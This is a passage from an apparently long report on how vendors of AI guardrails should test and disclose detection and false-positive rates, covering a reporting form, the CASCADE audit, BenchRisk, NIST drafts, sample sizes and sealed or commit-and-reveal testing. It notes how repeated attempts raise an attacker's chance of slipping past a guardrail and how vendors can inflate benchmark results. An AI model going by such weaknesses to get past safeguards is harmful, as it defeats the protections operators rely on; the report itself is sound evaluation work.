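| Cases | Sources; share the vendor wrote or generated; number left without duplicates and variants; overlap with training material; results for each source | CASCADE's wrappers and copies |
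| Oracle | Who or what labelled the cases, and whether they saw the verdicts; agreement with people on a random sample; cases dropped, and why | Circular oracles |
| Catch rate | Fraction, percentage and 95% bound | Terms such as "detection efficacy" |
| False-positive rate | The same, with ordinary and deliberately difficult text kept apart | A "0%" from 13 cases |
| Referrals | Share of attacks and of harmless cases referred; both rates with referrals counted as flags, and again without | The FDA's advice on unclear results |
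| Repeat runs | Share of cases that get the same verdict five times in a row | Language models vary their answers |
| Precision | At 1 attack in 100, in 1,000 and in 10,000 requests | The base-rate fallacy |
| Adaptive attacks | What the attackers knew, hours, attempts, successes | Auto Mode's conflicting results |
| Tester and payer | Names, date of registration, and anyone who could stop publication | Evolv's "fully independent" test |
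| Expiry | Six months after the test at most; "earlier version" once the vendor replaces the product | Epic's two sepsis models |

Even a product's developers can get the threshold entry wrong. CASCADE's developers, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, found four different values for one threshold in its released code. The files a customer would use to install the product contained a value that wasn't used in the test. The developers worked out the right one from a pattern in the scores.

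Repeat runs matter because an attacker can try again. If a guardrail catches a particular attack nine times out of ten, an attacker who sends it ten times has a 65% chance of getting it through. CASCADE's language model reviewed 360 groups of identical texts and gave conflicting verdicts within 23 of them. Researchers at Princeton University recommend running every task several times in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), and used five runs in their own study of 14 AI models. They point out that one system can fail on the same tasks every time, which lets somebody fix those failures, while another with the same accuracy fails on different tasks each time.

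### Ten items from the CASCADE audit

Much of the form comes from the ten-item checklist at the end of the CASCADE audit. The right-hand column shows which of those items the form includes.

| What developers should report | Adopted? |
|---|---|
| 1. How they turned each verdict into "flagged" or "not flagged", and how many cases received each verdict | Yes |
| 2. The share of cases referred, and the share of blocks that were right | Yes |
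| 3. Where the cases came from, how many derive from other cases, and results for each source | Yes |
| 4. The score of a trivial rule that reads only the templates or wrappers | Yes, if the test used any |
| 5. Which original each variant comes from, and the results for both | In part: the number of originals |
| 6. Duplicates and overlap with training material, and results without them | Yes |
| 7. Evidence that the configurations compared share components, and that each layer received the right kind of input | No |
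| 8. Whether earlier inputs affect later verdicts | Yes, under repeat runs |
| 9. The score, threshold and verdict for every case | In part: for the tester, not the public |
| 10. How they chose the threshold, and on which data | Yes |

Item 7 mainly concerns developers who publish results for each layer, while a buyer switches on the whole product. Leaving it out risks missing faults like the one it would have revealed in CASCADE, whose output guard was reading the wrong text. From grade 3 upwards, the tester should go through the set-up with the vendor before starting. Publishing everything under item 9 would expose the sealed cases, so the full records go only to the tester and anyone who audits the test.

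None of the ten items covers human agreement with the labels, adaptive attacks, who paid for the testing or an expiry date. The missing check on labels matters for CASCADE itself. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş read eight of its false positives, chosen at random after excluding those that only the rule engine had raised. One was an explicit request for software to hijack a vehicle's controls, which CASCADE was right to flag despite the benign label. Eight cases are too few to estimate the rate of label errors, but a vendor that had people check the labels could report one.

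### Ratings for benchmarks

A buyer might prefer to have someone else judge the test. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) rates 26 well-known language model benchmarks, none of them built for guardrails. Its method, BenchRisk, lists 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users and 196 precautions against them.

BenchRisk gives each fault a severity between 0 and 1 and a starting likelihood of 1, the worst case. Risk is severity times likelihood, and precautions reduce one or both. For example, one fault is that developers may be able to run a benchmark as often as they like, and its severity is 0.8. Restricting the runs cuts the likelihood by 0.7, so the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24 and the benchmark earns the difference, 0.56 points. BenchRisk adds up these points under five headings (longevity, correctness, comprehensiveness, consistency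 and intelligibility) and converts each total to a scale of 0 to 100.

The benchmarks did worst on longevity, meaning how long a score stays informative. Twenty-four of the 26 scored 28 or less, mostly because academics publish their test data so that others can repeat their work. The best overall, AILuminate, averaged 74. It keeps its judge model private because a developer with a copy could build it into the product, block whatever it flags and get a perfect score. The same risk applies directly to guardrails.

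BenchRisk has weaknesses as a certificate. Its severities are expert estimates, and at least one of the researchers also worked on AILuminate. When five of the researchers rated the same benchmark separately, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 precautions. McGregor and colleagues also plan to let benchmark makers rate themselves without supplying evidence, so those ratings would have the same problem as vendors' claims about their own products.

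BenchRisk works better as a checklist. Any sealed test should include two of its precautions, limiting the number of runs and keeping the judge private. Its results are also a good reason to leave an overall score off the reporting form. For example, the WinoGrande benchmark's average of 51 hides an 86 for consistency and a 4 for longevity.

### What NIST currently recommends

The closest official guidance is AI 800-2, a draft that NIST released in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Judging by the Princeton comment, the draft recommends that evaluators quantify their uncertainty, consider publishing results for individual test items as well as totals, and qualify their claims. The form includes the recommendations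 on quantifying uncertainty and qualifying claims in full. Comments closed on March 31, and NIST appears not to have published a final version by early December.

The draft concentrates on what models can do rather than on the products that guard them. NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes that includes those of the US, the UK, Japan and the EU, completed its own guidance in July, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). That guidance explicitly excludes tests of safeguards and adversarial testing (NAAIMES, 2026). So there is not yet an official method that guardrail vendors can cite or that buyers can hold them to.

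Parts of NIST's other work are still useful here. AI 800-3, a February report, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and demonstrates statistical methods for this on 22 leading models. An advertised catch rate nearly always measures performance on a fixed benchmark, but buyers naturally read it as performance on the wider population. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a NIST draft from August, sets out four stages for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives, which is similar in approach to a grade 5 trial.

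Two drafts came out in November. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things. When testers report in the form's entry on adaptive attacks that the attackers failed, they could use these terms to describe those attackers. The newest draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is about how much AI adds to what people can do, and is open for comment until February 22.

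### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a vendor expects to catch 95% of attacks and wants the estimate to be within two percentage points of the true rate, at 95% confidence. The usual formula for the number of cases is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *p* is the expected rate and *d* is the margin. With *p* = 0.95 and *d* = 0.02, *n* comes to 457, or about 460 attacks.

| Aim | Independent cases needed |
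|---|---|
| Catch rate of about 95%, within 5 points | 73 |
| Catch rate of about 95%, within 2 points | 457 |
| Catch rate of about 95%, within 1 point | 1,825 |
| False-positive rate below 0.1%, with no false alarms | 2,995 |
| False-positive rate below 0.1%, with one false alarm | 4,742 |

Halving the margin of error requires four times as many attacks. To measure a separate rate for each of five kinds of attack to within two percentage points, a vendor needs about 460 attacks of each kind, or 2,300 in total.

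To show with 95% confidence that its false-positive rate is below 0.1%, a vendor needs to test at least 3,000 harmless cases without a false alarm. Even a product with a true rate of 0.03% has only a 41% chance of passing that test. Planning for about 4,750 cases from the start allows for one false alarm. The vendor must fix the number in advance. If it tests 3,000 cases, sees a false alarm and then adds more until the upper bound falls below 0.1%, it can no longer claim 95% confidence.

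#### Why variants don't count

All these numbers assume independent cases, but a guardrail tends to catch all variants of an attack or none. Statisticians correct for this with

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

where *m* is the number of variants of each attack and *r* measures how closely the verdicts on them agree, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (always the same).

Suppose a test uses 460 attacks, made up of 46 ideas with ten variants each. If *r* is 1, the test gives only as much information as 46 independent attacks, and the margin of error grows from 2 points to 6.3. If *r* is 0.5, it gives as much as about 84, and the margin is 4.7 points. Variants are still useful because they show whether rewording an attack defeats the guardrail, but the vendor should count ideas when it calculates the margin.

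CASCADE shows that the effective sample size can fall between the number of groups and the number of texts. When Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş recalculated their intervals by resampling whole groups of related texts, the intervals became about a third wider, as if the test had a little over half as many cases. That is a much smaller loss than going from 5,000 texts to 1,286 groups would suggest. A vendor that records which original each variant came from can do the same calculation instead of guessing *r*.

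### Running a sealed test

The simplest way for a tester to keep its test cases from the vendor is to have the vendor deliver a packaged copy of the product. The tester runs the copy on a computer with no internet connection and then deletes it. Vendors don't want to give outsiders their models, so a contract protects the model.

NIST started a similar programme in July 2026, which it calls a sequestered testbed (NIST, 2026). Developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs them on data they have never seen. *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* says that NIST protects both models and data as controlled information and publishes the results. The first tasks involve quantum devices, genomics and video, not guardrails. NIST warns that a result is not an endorsement and that a model may perform differently on new data.

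Many guardrails run only on the vendor's own servers, so the tester has to send its test cases there, and the vendor could keep them. In that situation, the tester should run the cases on all the competing products at about the same time and then retire them. Writing new cases for each round is expensive, but if the tester reused old ones, the scores would reflect how well vendors had prepared for them.

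#### Commit and reveal

AgentShield, a public benchmark for products that protect AI agents, lets vendors run the test themselves without handing over their product. The scheme has four steps:

1. The vendor commits to a model by submitting its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file. Changing the file would change the fingerprint.
2. The benchmark's operator reveals a random number, which determines the cases in the test.
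3. The vendor runs the test on its own computers.
4. The vendor submits the results with a digital signature, and the operator verifies them.

According to AgentShield, this procedure prevents vendors from choosing convenient cases, swapping the model, or altering or forging results. The order of the steps helps because a vendor that has already committed can't choose a model and cases to suit each other.

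But a hash only identifies a file and can't show that the file produced the answers. The vendor could run something else, or let an employee correct the mistakes before signing. To rule this out, somebody would have to rerun the committed model, or the vendor would have to use hardware that certifies which program it ran. A vendor can also tune its product on all 537 of AgentShield's cases before it commits, because they are public, and drawing a random subset afterwards doesn't prevent that. Nor does a commitment show whether the labels are right or whether customers get the same model.

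AgentGuard, which tops AgentShield's leaderboard, took part through this scheme, and the page lists its result as "zero false positives". Only 65 of the cases are harmless, so its false-positive rate could be as high as 4.5%. AgentShield's maintainer, who posts as doronp, also runs AgentGuard and disclosed this when announcing the benchmark. Anyone can inspect the cases and the scoring code, which is more than most vendors offer. With a completed form, AgentGuard's result would reach grade 2.

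A testing laboratory can publish a hash of its sealed test set before the test and release the cases once it retires them. Anyone can then confirm that the laboratory didn't swap cases after seeing the results.

### What remains of "99% detection, zero false positives"

Imagine a vendor whose website has exactly this claim, with nothing to support it. That is grade 1. A buyer sends the vendor the form, and the vendor fills it in honestly:

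| Entry | Vendor's answer |
|---|---|
| Product | Version 2.3, with a threshold tuned on the test cases; customers now get version 2.5 |
| Attacks | 1,000, made from 50 ideas with 20 variants each |
| Harmless cases | 200, all written by staff |
| Oracle | A language model; nobody checked its labels |
| Verdicts on attacks | 940 blocked, 50 referred, 10 missed (all variants of one idea) |
| Verdicts on harmless cases | None blocked, 6 referred, 194 passed |
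| Repeat runs and adaptive attacks | None |
| Tester and payer | The vendor |

The vendor claims that its product caught 99% of attacks and wrongly flagged no harmless cases. Each figure is correct on its own, but the vendor counted referrals as successes when the case was an attack and ignored them when it was harmless. If referrals count as flags in both cases, the product caught 99% of attacks and wrongly flagged 3% of harmless cases. If they don't, it caught 94% of attacks and wrongly flagged no harmless cases.

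The margins of error are also wide. The guardrail reliably caught 49 of the 50 ideas, so its catch rate on new ideas could be as low as 91%. It raised 6 false alarms in 200 cases, so its false-positive rate could be as high as 5.8%. Both limits are still too favorable to the guardrail, because the vendor tuned the threshold on these cases and nobody knows how many labels are wrong.

If a guardrail catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 3% of harmless requests, and 1 request in 100 is an attack, 25% of its alerts will be real. That share falls to 3.2% if 1 request in 1,000 is an attack, and to 0.3% if 1 in 10,000 is. A buyer who believed the advertisement would expect every alert to be real.

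The vendor could still fairly advertise this: "In our own test, version 2.3 reliably flagged attacks based on 49 of 50 ideas, and blocked or referred 6 of 200 harmless prompts. Nobody outside the company has tested it." That is decent evidence that the product recognises a good range of attacks its makers know about, and the completed form earns it grade 2, marked "earlier version". Going further would require a few hundred more attack ideas, a few thousand real messages and an independent tester. It would probably also require a better product, because testing more cases won't bring a 3% false-positive rate below 0.1%.

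### Objections

Most small vendors can afford to meet grade 2. If two people each spend a minute labelling each of 460 attacks and 3,000 harmless messages, the work takes about 115 hours, or roughly three weeks for one person. Finding 460 distinct attacks will take longer. A vendor that can't manage this can still report honestly by testing fewer cases and publishing wider bounds. The higher grades do favour companies with money, and buyers should consider this before demanding grade 4 for a low-risk chatbot. Several small vendors could also share the cost of one sealed set, since a tester can run ten products on it almost as easily as one.

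Sealed test sets become less useful over time because cases leak and attackers change their methods. The expiry date applies only to results, so a tester could also replace a third of the cases in each round and report scores on the old and new cases separately. If a product does well on the old cases and badly on the new ones, the old cases have probably leaked, or the new ones are harder. Running an unchanged product on both would help to tell which.

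Publishing the form could help attackers, but the risk is manageable because the form contains only totals and no attack text. A breakdown by type of attack shows where a product is weak, so a tester could give the vendor a set time to fix a weakness before publishing that part. Withholding the overall catch rate is harder to justify, because a serious attacker can test whether a guardrail stops a given attack, while most buyers can't.

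Laboratories depend on fees at every grade that involves them, and disclosure doesn't change who pays. It would help if the vendor paid a fixed fee before the test, with no later charge for the right to advertise the result, because the laboratory would then earn the same whatever the score. Large buyers could also pay for a test together, since they would lose most from an inflated result.

Frequent product updates raise the hardest objection to answer. A vendor that releases a new version every two weeks can't wait for a laboratory to test each one, and running the sealed set on every release would gradually make its scores less reliable. Suppose a vendor submits 20 versions that each have a true catch rate of 95% but make different mistakes. On 460 attacks, the best of the 20 would score about 97% by luck alone, and the vendor would naturally advertise that score.

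As a workable compromise, the vendor could repeat its own disclosed test for every release and submit to a sealed test twice a year. An advertisement would then say, "Version 4.0 caught 95% in a sealed test in March. The current version, 4.6, has passed only our own tests." If a new version does clearly worse on the vendor's own test than the version that took the sealed test, the vendor should withdraw the March figure without waiting for it to expire.
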